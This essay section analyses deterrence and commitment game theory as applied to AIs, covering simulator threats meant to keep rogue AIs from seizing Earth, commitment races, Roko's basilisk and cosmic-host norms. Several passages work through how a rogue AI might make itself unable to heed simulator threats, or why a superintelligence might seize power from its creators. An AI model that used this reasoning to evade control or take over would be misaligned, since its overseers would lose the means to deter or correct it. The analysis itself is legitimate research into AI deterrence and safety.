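*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, examines how to make threats believable. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) sums up some of the odd results: someone who wants to deter another person may benefit from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking relevant information. The chain could reduce its options by depositing a bond that it forfeits if it ever shares a market. If the bond is worth more than 2, fighting is better for the chain than sharing, even in the last town.

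The chain could also rely on its reputation if its rivals are slightly unsure whether it prefers price wars to sharing a market. Trockel (1986), who considers credibility the crucial point in the debate about Selten's game, cites 1982 papers by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts. Their models include a small chance that the chain does prefer price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing a market would reveal that it is ordinary. With Selten's payoffs, Kreps and Wilson's model implies that a rival stays out if the chance that the chain prefers price wars is above 1/2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left, including the rival's own. A chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep out the first 11 rivals.

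AIs that can inspect each other's code could use both methods. An AI could publish a program that always retaliates, which would make it a natural fighter by design. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might also commit itself by handing a task to a subordinate AI with instructions others can audit. But a commitment is binding only to the extent that its owner cannot cancel it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate them to AIs and makes mistaken ones harder to correct.

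Commitment can also remove threats. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) discusses games in which each agent first rules out some of its available actions and then chooses among the rest. An agent that rules out attacking may persuade others to cooperate. A strong AI could reassure its neighbours by giving up the ability to raid them, provided they could check that it had done so.

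None of this helps a hidden simulator much. In the model by Duclaux and colleagues, a program may receive the same belief about its opponent whichever program it faces. The belief then gives it no information about that opponent, so the player who submitted the program is in effect just choosing an action in the ordinary game. A target that can't see the simulator's code is in the same position. It reacts to what it believes about simulators in general, so any one simulator can skip a punishment that goes against its own interests without making its threat less effective.

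A hidden simulator also cannot build a reputation by punishing offenders openly inside the simulation. Other simulated AIs would learn to fear it, but an AI in base reality would see no such punishments and conclude that it was safe. The deterrent works in base reality only if both worlds look the same, so the simulator has to punish in secret or wait until the simulation has served its purpose.

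A simulator may still have its own reasons to punish once the test is over. It might value justice, have to obey laws in its own world, or run so many tests that a fixed rule is easier than deciding each case. The target has to estimate how common such simulators are. If it thinks half of the simulators that forbid theft would let a thief go after the test, the probability it assigns to punishment is halved, and the penalty has to be about twice as large to deter it.

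### Whether carrying out a threat can be rational

Philosophers argued over a similar problem during the Cold War. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that forming the intention is nevertheless right, because it will very probably prevent the attack, and then nobody has to act on it.

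But Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good leader could not form this intention. Such a leader knows that the reasons against retaliating would be conclusive, and can't sincerely plan to ignore them. Kavka calls him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue", because he could form the intention only by making himself less rational or less good.

Kavka later showed that the difficulty also arises outside morality. In his "toxin puzzle", a perceptive scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning, you either have the money or you don't, so drinking the toxin can only hurt you. The puzzle is whether you can sincerely intend to drink it when you know this in advance.

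Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that you can intend to drink the toxin, and that you should then drink it. He tests a commitment by asking whether someone who carries it out is better off than if they had never made it. The commitment to drink the toxin passes because the person ends up ill but a million dollars richer. A farmer's promise to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own also passes, if both farmers do better by working together than alone.

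Threats usually fail the same test. In Gauthier's example, two farmers maintain a lane together. When one plans to stop contributing, the other threatens to let the lane fall apart. If the first farmer stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the second with no usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone, so he would have been better off never making the threat. A rational farmer who foresees this can't make the threat sincerely.

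Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence in 1984 on the grounds that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to act on it. He had to withdraw that defence under his new test. The test still allows some threats as part of a general policy. For example, a company that always punishes price-cutting may lose money on one occasion but still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The test can't justify what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic" threat, because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never adopted the policy.

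The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to carry it out. Gauthier had called it inconsistent to accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so he can judge them differently. Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), sides with Gauthier's earlier view that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

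Lewis also lists ways to avoid the paradox, such as making retaliation automatic, inspiring fear of uncontrollable rage, leaving the response uncertain or staking one's reputation. An AI can make retaliation automatic by writing it into its code. Its neighbours can then read what the program will do, so they don't need to know whether retaliation would be rational. The philosophical dispute matters more for a hidden simulator, because the target has little basis for predicting its behaviour except what a rational simulator would do.

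Nelson's promise does badly on Gauthier's later test, because people would have to keep it only in the future where the friendly AI came first, and keeping it in that future just makes them worse off. A general policy doesn't help, because they would run every simulation in that same future. They might still keep the promise if they cared about what happened in futures that didn't come about, or if they reasoned as Gauthier did in 1984. A rogue AI deciding whether to believe them would need some idea of how likely they were to keep it for either reason.

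### Making oneself unable to heed a threat

Even a credible threat has no effect on a target that can't understand it. One commenter on Nelson's proposal pointed out that a rogue AI could, before looking at the outside world, alter itself so that it didn't understand threats from simulators. Nelson hoped to gain an advantage by making his promise before the AI existed, but anyone who simulates the AI from the beginning will see it make this change first. The simulator then has no reason to threaten the AI, because threats can't influence it.

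As a possible answer, the same commenter suggested that the simulator could resolve to punish the AI even if the AI had made itself unable to understand. An AI that foresaw this might decide not to alter itself.

Another commenter worked out when the alteration would pay, using Nelson's AI that wants to finish a long calculation. The argument needs three probabilities, all estimated by the AI:

- *Pg* is the probability that it finishes the calculation if it spares the Earth.
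- *Pb* is the probability that it finishes if it turns the Earth into computing hardware.
- *Pn* is the probability that it isn't in a simulation.

If the AI makes itself ignore threats, it will take over the Earth. In base reality it finishes with probability *Pb*, and in a simulation it fails because the simulator switches it off. Its overall chance of success is *Pb* × *Pn*. If it remains able to heed threats, it spares the Earth and succeeds with probability *Pg* in either case. Ignoring threats therefore pays only if

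*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

Suppose *Pb* is 0.999 and *Pg* is 0.99. The AI should ignore threats only if *Pn* is above 0.991, so a 1 per cent chance of being in a simulation is enough reason to heed them.

This calculation treats *Pn* as fixed, and so misses the point of the original objection. If simulators don't bother with AIs that ignore threats, an AI that ignores them is less likely to be in a simulation. Suppose there is one simulation for every real AI that heeds threats, but only a fraction *f* as many for every real AI that ignores them, because the other simulators give up. An AI that ignores threats then has a *Pn* of 1/(1 + *f*), and ignoring them pays whenever

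*f* < *Pb*/*Pg* − 1.

With the same numbers, the right-hand side is 1/110. The AI should ignore threats if fewer than one in 110 simulators would persist, and heed them if more would. Threats can work here even if persistent simulators are quite rare, because the AI gives up so little by sparing the Earth. For an AI that could seize the shares of 99 equal neighbours, *Pb*/*Pg* is about 100, so it would ignore threats even if every simulator persisted.

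A simulator that persists must use a lot of resources to run and punish AIs that can't respond, in order to influence other AIs that might. This is the same problem as with the last town. An AI might therefore expect few simulators to persist, unless they had some other reason to simulate AIs like it.

The calculation also leaves out a drawback of the alteration. An AI with powerful neighbours has to understand ordinary retaliation, or it will start fights that it can't win. It would have to disable its reasoning about simulators but still be able to predict what its neighbours would do, including neighbours that run copies of it to decide how to treat it.

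### Commitment races

The simulator and the AI each want to commit first, the simulator to punishing the AI and the AI to ignoring its threats. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a general danger for agents that judge every action only by its expected consequences. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other.

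Agents may predict each other without ever meeting, so committing "first" means committing before learning what the other has committed to, which need not mean earlier in clock time. An agent can therefore lose the chance to commit first by thinking about its opponent for too long.

Two AIs may each make a commitment before learning of the other's, and then have to fight. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers what the other has done.

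Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can demand 60 per cent of it. If only one makes the demand, the other settles for 40. If neither does, they split the resource equally, and if both do, they fight a war that leaves each with 10. Let *r* be the probability that the other AI has already made the demand. Making the demand gives an average of 60(1 − *r*) + 10*r*, and holding back gives 50(1 − *r*) + 40*r*, so the demand is better if *r* is below one quarter. If each AI puts *r* at one in five, both will make the demand and end up with 10. Each chose reasonably given what it believed, but any other outcome would have left both better off.

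Even AIs that only want to resist bullying can have this problem. Kokotajlo imagines two that commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could have gained.

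Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of energy. The first can use at most 50 units, while the second can use all 100. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. If the first AI insists on Nash and the second on Kalai–Smorodinsky, together they demand about 117 units. Both have already committed to punishing bullies, and each now regards the other as one.

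Kokotajlo argues that even advanced AIs may not foresee this, because they will want to commit themselves early, perhaps before they are wise enough to do it well. He answers the objection that costly fights are rare among people by arguing that an AI can make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and may have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes justify more work on it.

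One proposed solution is for each AI to ignore information that would weaken its bargaining position. It would then have no need to rush to make commitments, because it could always do what it would have wanted to commit itself to earlier. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, in which an AI overlooks a fairer option. But if both AIs disregard each other's demands, they are still in a game of chicken, and each will demand more if it expects the other to give way.

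*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first proposed that an AI could avoid being influenced by the other side if it made its own commitment before simulating them. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw and revised the claim to say only that the method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

### Refusing threats

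An AI might try to discourage threats by never giving in to them. This works if the people or AIs making threats can predict its refusal and would lose by carrying them out. If they carry out their threats anyway, the AI suffers the full penalty every time.

Under a softer policy, an AI sometimes gives in to threats, but too rarely for the threatener to gain from making them. In one version, which DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy", an AI makes fair demands and rejects unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. Suppose one AI proposes how to divide 10 units of energy, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The second AI thinks 5 is fair. If the first offers only 4, it would keep 6, so the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first can then expect slightly less than the 5 it would have got by making a fair offer. If it offers only 1, it would keep 9, so the second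 accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

The same idea works for extortion. Let *D* be what the extortionist gains if the target gives in, and *c* what it costs to carry out the threat. If the target gives in with probability *p*, extortion doesn't pay as long as *pD* is less than (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*p* < *c*/(*D* + *c*).

If *D* is 10 and *c* is 5, the target can give in almost a third of the time and still discourage threats. If *c* is only 0.1, it has to refuse about 99 per cent of the time. A simulator with complete control over its target's world may be able to punish it at almost no loss to itself, so the target would have to refuse nearly every demand and accept the punishment. If the simulator loses nothing by punishing, even total refusal gives it no reason to stop. Its threats are also more believable when it loses little by carrying them out.

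DiGiovanni doubts that fair policies will prevent conflict by themselves. They work if nearly everyone adopts one, or if extortionists adjust their behaviour to the target's policy. But the target has made its policy independent of what the extortionist does, to avoid exploitation, and the extortionist can likewise make its demand regardless of the target's policy. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, because a wider range of agents would accept fair demands than unfair ones.

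A proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which DiGiovanni also discusses, might let AIs with different ideas of fairness avoid a war. Each side would list deals that are progressively less fair to itself but also slightly worse for the other side. Both would work down their lists until they reached a deal they could both accept. Neither would gain by exaggerating what it was owed, because each concession it won would leave it slightly worse off.

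DiGiovanni gives a reason why one side might refuse to take part in the procedure. Suppose an AI called Clippy expects a rival called Friendly to back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a war and may demand more. Clippy would therefore rather keep the risk of war, which makes Friendly cautious. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

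Lewis's distinction applies to targets as well as enforcers. It may be right to become an agent that refuses threats, yet wrong to refuse once someone has made a threat and is certain to carry it out. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, rejects this distinction. Under the theory, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in the mind of anyone predicting the agent. On this view, an agent that would give in when threatened is partly responsible for attracting the threat. The theory has had little success in academic philosophy. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's referee report on a paper about the theory, argues that it is mistaken.

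Current language models sometimes refuse to give in to threats. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), AI agents that rejected a proposal despite another agent's threats usually identified the coercion and said it had no bearing on their decision. Other researchers are working on surrogate goals, which would draw threats away from what an AI really values (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026).

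### Extortion and law enforcement

An AI that refuses to give in to extortion still has to recognise it. Gauthier treats a threat as a commitment to do something that would hurt both sides. By this definition, a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying isn't making a threat, because it gains by taking the house. But a state that imprisons thieves is making one, because prisons are expensive. An AI that ignored every threat that would hurt whoever carried it out would therefore ignore the criminal law as well as extortion.

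It would also ignore most simulated deterrents, including ones that protect its neighbours. "Leave their shares alone or I will punish you" has the same structure as "give me your share or I will punish you", because in both cases the simulator imposes a harm only to change what the target does.

The difference between law enforcement and extortion has to come from what the target owes. The farmer who threatens to let the lane fall apart wants his neighbour to pay a fair share of the upkeep, which seems closer to law enforcement. But he can call the share fair only because they both use the lane and have always maintained it together. The agents in Kokotajlo's account ignore such history and consider only the consequences available now, so they cannot distinguish a police officer from a bully who makes an equally credible threat.

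AIs that care about history may still disagree about it. If two AIs both claim a star, each will see its own warning to keep away as defending its property and the other's as extortion. If both have committed to resisting extortion, they will fight, and an outside enforcer can prevent this only if both accept its decision about who owns the star.

A more practical test is whether an AI would want everyone to heed a certain kind of threat if it didn't know whether it would be making such threats, obeying them or relying on them for protection. Most AIs in a civilisation of equals would accept a rule against raiding on this basis, but few would accept a duty to hand over their property to anyone who threatened them. The test has less appeal for an AI that already knows it is strong enough to raid the others and doesn't need their protection.

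### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat from a future simulator was aimed at people. In 2010, a user of the forum LessWrong called Roko imagined a superintelligence that wanted to do as much good as possible. The sooner it existed, the more people it could save, so it would want people in the past to have done all they could to make a good outcome more likely. Roko suggested it might punish those who had known this but had not given all the money they could spare, perhaps by simulating them. Fear of this punishment might then make people give more now.

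Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped make it famous. People named the idea after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because the threat applies only to those who have heard of it.

Most decision theorists who have discussed the argument think that the threat fails. By the time the AI exists, people have already given or not given their money, and punishing them can't bring its creation forward. Like the chain store in the last town, it does better not to punish. It might still do so if it followed the principle that Gauthier defended in 1984, but then it would matter whether people in the past could tell that it would follow that principle. They couldn't read its code or predict its decisions in any detail, so they would have given the same amount whether or not it was going to punish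 them. It would therefore gain nothing by punishing them.

People can also refuse, and if nobody would give money because of such a threat, even an AI that followed Gauthier's earlier principle would have no reason to make it. Anyone who takes the possibility seriously also has to consider other possible AIs, including one that would punish people for giving in to blackmail. The argument doesn't show which of these AIs is more likely.

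Nelson's proposal avoids some of these problems because a real person makes the promise openly and the target can read it. AIs that could read one another's code would be easier to threaten than Roko's readers were. They could verify that an enforcer would carry out its threat, and the enforcer could verify whether they would give in.

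## Which rules the punishment would enforce

AIs that believe a threat and heed it will obey whatever rule it enforces. In the raiding game, the AIs would have welcomed the rule, but the mathematics doesn't require this. The folk theorem also allows outcomes that are terrible for everyone.

### A hell that nobody wants

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor imagined a hundred prisoners in cages, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. In every ten-second round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the hundred settings. The prisoners' bodies repair themselves, so the heat never kills them, and all they want is to be cooler. They would be comfortable enough if everyone chose 30, but every dial is set to 99.

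The prisoners follow a rule that sets the number everyone must choose. That number stays at 99 as long as everyone chooses it. If anyone chooses a different number, it rises to 100 for the next round.

Suppose one prisoner chooses 30 for a single round. The temperature drops to (99 × 99 + 30)/100 = 98.31, so the prisoner gains 0.69 degrees. In the next round everyone chooses 100, and the prisoner loses 1 degree. If the prisoner instead keeps choosing 30 while the other 99 choose 100, the temperature stays at 99.3, which is still worse than 99. A prisoner who expects everyone else to follow the rule therefore does best to follow it too.

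Many of Taylor's readers couldn't see why anyone would punish a prisoner for cooling the room. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* restates the example with a permanent penalty, in which everyone chooses 100 forever after a single departure from 99. One reader objected that this threat isn't credible. The objection is correct for the permanent penalty, which is an empty threat like the chain store's price war. Once the punishment has started, nothing a prisoner does can make it worse, so each would do better to choose 30.

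Taylor's one-round penalty doesn't have this flaw, because it also punishes anyone who fails to join in the punishment. A prisoner who chooses 30 during the penalty round lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees, but this counts as another departure, so the penalty lasts another round and makes that round 1 degree hotter. Each prisoner therefore prefers to join in, provided they care about the next round at least 70 per cent as much as the present one.

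### How the prisoners could escape

The rule only deters prisoners who act alone. If two prisoners stay at 30 and the other 98 punish them by choosing 100, the temperature is 98.6, and everyone is better off than before. At lower norms, more prisoners would have to rebel to achieve this, three at a norm of 98 and 29 at a norm of 80.

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* argues that one stubborn enough rebel could free everybody. If one prisoner chooses 30 degrees whatever happens, the norm stays at 100 and the others face no further penalty. Each of them can then cool the room by 0.7 degrees by choosing 30, so they all do.

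This escape works because a single offender triggers the full penalty, so the post proposes a penalty that grows with the number of offenders. The norm starts lower, say at 89, and rises by one degree for each offender in the previous round, so it takes 11 rebels to push it to 100. Until then, another prisoner who joined the rebellion for a round would lower the temperature by at most 0.7 degrees, but the others would raise it by about 0.9 or more when they turned up their dials. The post estimates that this design can withstand nearly 30 rebels if the norm starts at about 70, which is much cooler than 99 but still unbearable.

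It is also unclear how the prisoners would have adopted such a rule. One reader of *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* simulated agents that could always choose 30, always choose 100, choose at random or follow the hellish rule. The agents started with random strategies and occasionally switched, usually to ones that had done well. In all ten runs, every agent ended up choosing 30 within 10,000 steps. This suggests the hell is unlikely to develop by trial and error. As another reader pointed out, the simulation doesn't show how long the hell would last if every agent started in it.

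A third reader suggested that the rule might once have been useful. Perhaps the room used to be freezing, so the prisoners agreed to punish anyone who turned down the heat, and when the room warmed up they had no way to discuss changing the rule. Alternatively, a tyrant might have imposed it.

### Punishing those who don't punish

Biologists and social scientists have studied the same mechanism in models of evolving groups. The best-known result comes from *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992), which models people who obey a rule and punish both anyone who breaks it and anyone who fails to punish. Once there are enough of these people and the penalties are large enough, everyone does best to conform, whether the rule helps the group, harms it or makes no difference. The writer Scott Alexander imagined an extreme case,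 a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who refuses, complains or doesn't help with the killing. Each citizen could hate the rule and still have good reason to enforce it.

Punishing people who don't punish solves a problem that also arises with useful rules. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, punishing an offender benefits the whole group but puts the punisher at a disadvantage. People who obey the rule but leave the punishing to others get the same benefit without the disadvantage. If they do better as a result, punishment dies out, and so does the rule.

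The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. His model has 20 agents who get regular chances to defect. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Any agent that sees the offence can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the offender loses 9. Agents differ in boldness, which is how much risk of being seen they will accept, and in vengefulness, which is how likely they are to punish. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with a few random mutations. Axelrod concluded that the agents would usually end up bold and rarely punish anyone.

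Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which an agent that sees an offence and ignores it can also receive a penalty of 9. Suppose the chance of being seen is one half and agents punish one time in seven. With 18 possible witnesses, an agent that ignores an offence expects to lose 18 × ½ × 1/7 × 9, or about 11.6. It can avoid this by punishing the offender, at a loss of 2. In principle, someone would also have to punish agents that ignored a breach of the metanorm, and so on without end. Axelrod avoided this by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness, which applied both to offenders and to agents that ignored offences. He found that metanorms could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

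In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's model with far more computing power than he had. His conclusion about metanorms held only in the short term. In longer runs, the starting conditions stopped mattering, and metanorms failed to prevent defection most of the time with his settings. Small changes to the settings could also reverse the results.

This finding is compatible with Boyd and Richerson's result, which is about whether an established rule can survive a few offenders. In Axelrod's model, random changes eventually wear the rule down. A civilisation of AIs that relied on its members to punish one another might therefore lose good rules over time as well as bad ones.

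### What harsher penalties add

Taylor uses the example to argue against punishment in general. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can already sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has defected. If they can also hurt each other by accepting some loss themselves, they can force each other into worse positions, which makes more bad outcomes stable.

For example, in the raiding game with a prize of 4, an AI can count on getting at least 1 by raiding. If its neighbour could also wreck its factories and leave it with −10, it would lose that guarantee, and the folk theorem would allow outcomes in which both AIs did far worse than if they had raided each other.

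But this argument assumes very patient players. In recursive joint simulation, retaliation that leaves a raider with a payoff of 1 prevents raids only if the chance *p* of another simulation is at least one third. If retaliation leaves it with −10 and the AIs are willing to carry it out, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, so *p* need only be at least one fourteenth. Harsher penalties can also restrain an AI that is too strong for its neighbours to stop by ordinary means. They make good rules enforceable in more situations, but they also make much worse rules enforceable.

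A simulator could enforce a bad rule more reliably than Taylor's prisoners could, because it doesn't need their help. It can punish a hundred rebels as easily as one, so adding rebels wouldn't weaken the penalty, and it doesn't have to wait for the rule to develop by trial and error. If the prisoners knew that a simulator wanted the room at 99 degrees and would torture anyone who disagreed, they would keep it at 99.

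### Simulators who want opposite things

If the simulator is hidden, its targets have to guess which rule it enforces. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager has the same problem. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they risk little by believing and might gain an infinite reward. But another god might reward unbelievers, or punish people for worshipping the wrong god. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. If the possible gods want opposite things, nobody can tell from the threat of punishment how to act.

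To apply this to the raiding game, let *a* be an AI's credence that it is in a simulation whose operator punishes raiding, and *b* its credence that it is in one whose operator punishes restraint. Either punishment costs it *L*, and a successful raid in base reality gains it *G*. Restraint is the better choice if

(*a* − *b*)*L* > (1 − *a* − *b*)*G*.

This is the condition from the brain race, with guesses about simulators instead of copies. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is zero, *L* must exceed 99 times *G*. If *a* stays at 0.01 and *b* is 0.009, *L* must exceed 981 times *G*. If *a* and *b* are equal, no penalty is large enough, and if *b* is larger, a harsher penalty gives the AI more reason to raid.

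The table shows how much the balance between them matters, assuming the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is in a simulation of one kind or the other.

| Share of these simulators that punish raiding | Loss needed to deter a raid |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 9 times the gain |
| 90% | more than 11.25 times |
| 60% | more than 45 times |
| 50.1% | more than 4,500 times |
| 50% | no loss is enough |

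The objection is stronger against an AI that thinks in ranges of probability, as Weatherson recommends. Suppose it puts the probability of punishment for raiding, *a*, between 0.01 and 0.05, and the probability of punishment for restraint, *b*, between 0.001 and 0.02. It thinks punishment for raiding is more likely on the whole, but it can't rule out that punishment for restraint is more likely. No penalty, however large, makes restraint the better choice across the whole range.

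But being able to imagine a simulator that punishes restraint doesn't show that it is as likely as one that punishes raiding. Many strange simulators would give an AI no reason to prefer either choice, such as one that tortures every AI whatever it does or one that never interferes. To cancel the deterrent, a simulator must punish AIs for leaving their neighbours alone, and it is hard to think of many reasons to do that. Hanson's bored simulators might prefer a war to centuries of peace, and others might want an AI ruthless enough to conquer something for them. Developers who want to know whether an AI is safe to deploy, however, have an obvious reason to reject one that robs its neighbours.

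Depending on the simulator's purpose, obedience could also be a mistake. Andrew Critch, who proved the result about length-limited DupocBots, distinguishes a simulation, which imitates some other world, from a "vivarium", which is built as a home for new forms of life. Critch says that in a simulation he might carry on as though he weren't in one, because the simulator wants an accurate imitation. In a vivarium, he might look for signs of what its creators expected of him. An AI in an imitative simulation might therefore serve the operator best by ignoring the possibility of punishment. Critch thinks people are more likely to be living in a vivarium than in a simulation, because there are so many more possible vivaria.

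For a rule as simple as "don't raid", an AI therefore has some reason to think that *a* is larger than *b*. It has much less basis for deciding how many copies of itself it may run, or who owns a star that two AIs claim. Bostrom and Critch both suggest that powerful civilisations might agree on norms that an AI could work out for itself.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos as a whole. He accepts that these beings might be in conflict, unconnected or completely united, but he gives several reasons why they might agree. Enlightened minds may come to want the same things. Societies that can redesign themselves with the help of AI advisers may settle on similar values, and he doesn't think humanity's failure to do so yet is strong evidence against this. Civilisations might also develop norms by dealing with each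 other or by predicting each other's choices. Even beings in conflict might agree on something, just as two countries at war may both wish that someone stronger would stop the fighting.

Agreement among simulators doesn't deter an AI that doesn't know what they agreed on. The AI might think that half of all simulators punish raiding and half punish restraint, or it might know that they all punish the same one but have no idea which. In both cases *a* equals *b*, and the AI has no reason to hold back.

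Bostrom describes only roughly what the norms might be. A "good cosmic citizen", he writes, would presumably be cooperative, respect the host's preferences and not assert itself too much. The host might let it use some resources for its own purposes. He leaves open how much influence each member would have over the norms, and the possibilities he mentions include one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy. Under the last of these, an AI might gain votes by stealing its neighbours' energy.

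The norms might also be appalling to humans. Bostrom considers the possibility that nearly all misaligned AIs go wrong in the same way. If most of the host consisted of such AIs and they shared a goal, the host might prefer that other civilisations also fail to align their AIs. A superintelligence that tried to please this host would have a reason to seize power from its creators.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what the norms are. That would help to separate *a* from *b*. But he also notes that some self-interested reasons for following moral norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have. The same intelligence that lets an AI discover what its simulators want may also let it discover that it has no simulators.

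*what can we say about the cosmic host* identifies five assumptions that Bostrom's argument depends on. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some useful sense, and at least some of them must be able to coordinate on a large scale. They must have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos. Some of those preferences must be morally binding on others, or at least prudent for them to follow. A superintelligence must also be able to discover these preferences. If each assumption had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

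If civilisations can't coordinate or don't care about distant places, there are fewer enforcers, so it takes a larger penalty to deter the AI. The commentary describes civilisations that might leave others alone because they are hiding from possible enemies, avoid interfering on principle, or are sleeping for billions of years until the universe is cold enough to compute more efficiently. None of these would punish an AI for restraint, so they don't cancel the threat from those that would punish it for raiding. But if the AI can't discover the enforcers' preferences, it has no good way to tell whether *a* is larger than *b*.

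The commentary also lists a few norms that might hold across very different civilisations. Each civilisation should keep its beliefs accurate, give some moral weight to every being that has moral status, put preventing extreme suffering first, cooperate with civilisations whose decisions are linked to its own, and avoid irreversible mistakes. These norms would give an AI definite rules to follow, and raiding a neighbour would be hard to reconcile with them. However, the list is meant for civilisations that are already reflective and cooperative, and the AI can't learn from it how many simulators belong to that group.

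The commentary's early tests of language models don't suggest much convergence. Different families of models tended to take different positions, and they stayed focused on human interests even when their instructions encouraged a wider view. These models are far weaker than a superintelligence would be, so the tests are only slight evidence about what it would conclude.

### Critch's acausal normalcy

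Critch starts from the idea that civilisations with no contact might still influence each other by reasoning about what the others would do, which is usually called acausal trade. He thinks a civilisation should ask which norms a whole society of such civilisations would find agreeable. He calls the result "acausal normalcy" because he expects these norms to be fairly ordinary, and he thinks moral philosophers have been trying to work them out for centuries. People often imagine acausal trade as a bargain with one particular alien mind. Critch thinks this is the wrong approach and leads people to worry about bargains with minds that would treat them badly, as in Roko's basilisk.

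This approach partly answers the cancelling objection, which is that anyone who imagines a simulator that rewards paperclips can just as easily imagine another that destroys them. Critch would set both aside and look for norms that a great many civilisations have reason to support. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin, a family's fence or a country's border. Respecting a boundary means not crossing it without the consent of whoever is inside. A raid on a neighbour's energy would clearly violate this norm.

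One reader doubted that such a society would have norms of this kind, and suggested that each civilisation might instead work out exactly what it valued and merge its goals with everyone else's. The reader also suspected that most of the participants would be misaligned AIs that other civilisations had created by accident. Critch replied that merging goals raises questions about boundaries too, since each side must decide whether to merge, on what terms, and how to deal with a partner that exaggerates its preferences. He didn't show that misaligned AIs would be rare. Such AIs might still respect one another's boundaries, but they would have less reason to protect anyone too weak to offer them something in return.

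Critch doesn't think these norms are compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

### Critch's Schelling goodness

In a later essay, Critch drew on Thomas Schelling's work on coordination without communication to try to show how very different minds could identify the same norm. Suppose two people agree to meet in Paris tomorrow, but all the phones stop working before they choose a place. Each must guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too, and many people would choose the Eiffel Tower. Critch argues that if ten strangers were trying to join the same meeting, everyone could be more confident in that answer and would therefore be more willing to go.

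Critch applies this to moral questions. Critch argues that if beings from every kind of successful civilisation were asked whether stealing is good or bad, and all of them were trying to give the most common answer, they would say "bad". Any complex system needs its parts to have reliable access to resources. If the parts constantly stole from one another, they would have to waste a great deal on defence and couldn't make long-term plans. This argument is short enough for very different minds to find, whereas the case for "stealing is good" depends on special circumstances. Everyone can see this difference and expect others to see it, so "bad" becomes the obvious choice. The same reasoning applies to theft between people, groups and whole civilisations.

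Of the proposals here, this one answers the problem of rival gods most directly. It gives a reason to expect more support for a rule against stealing than for the opposite rule, without assuming that aliens share human tastes. Critch also points out that an exact tie is very unlikely, and that a 50.1 per cent majority is enough to settle the answer. But a majority that small would make a very weak deterrent. As the table shows, if only 50.1 per cent of punishing simulators objected to raiding, the threatened loss would have to be more than 4,500 times the gain to deter it.

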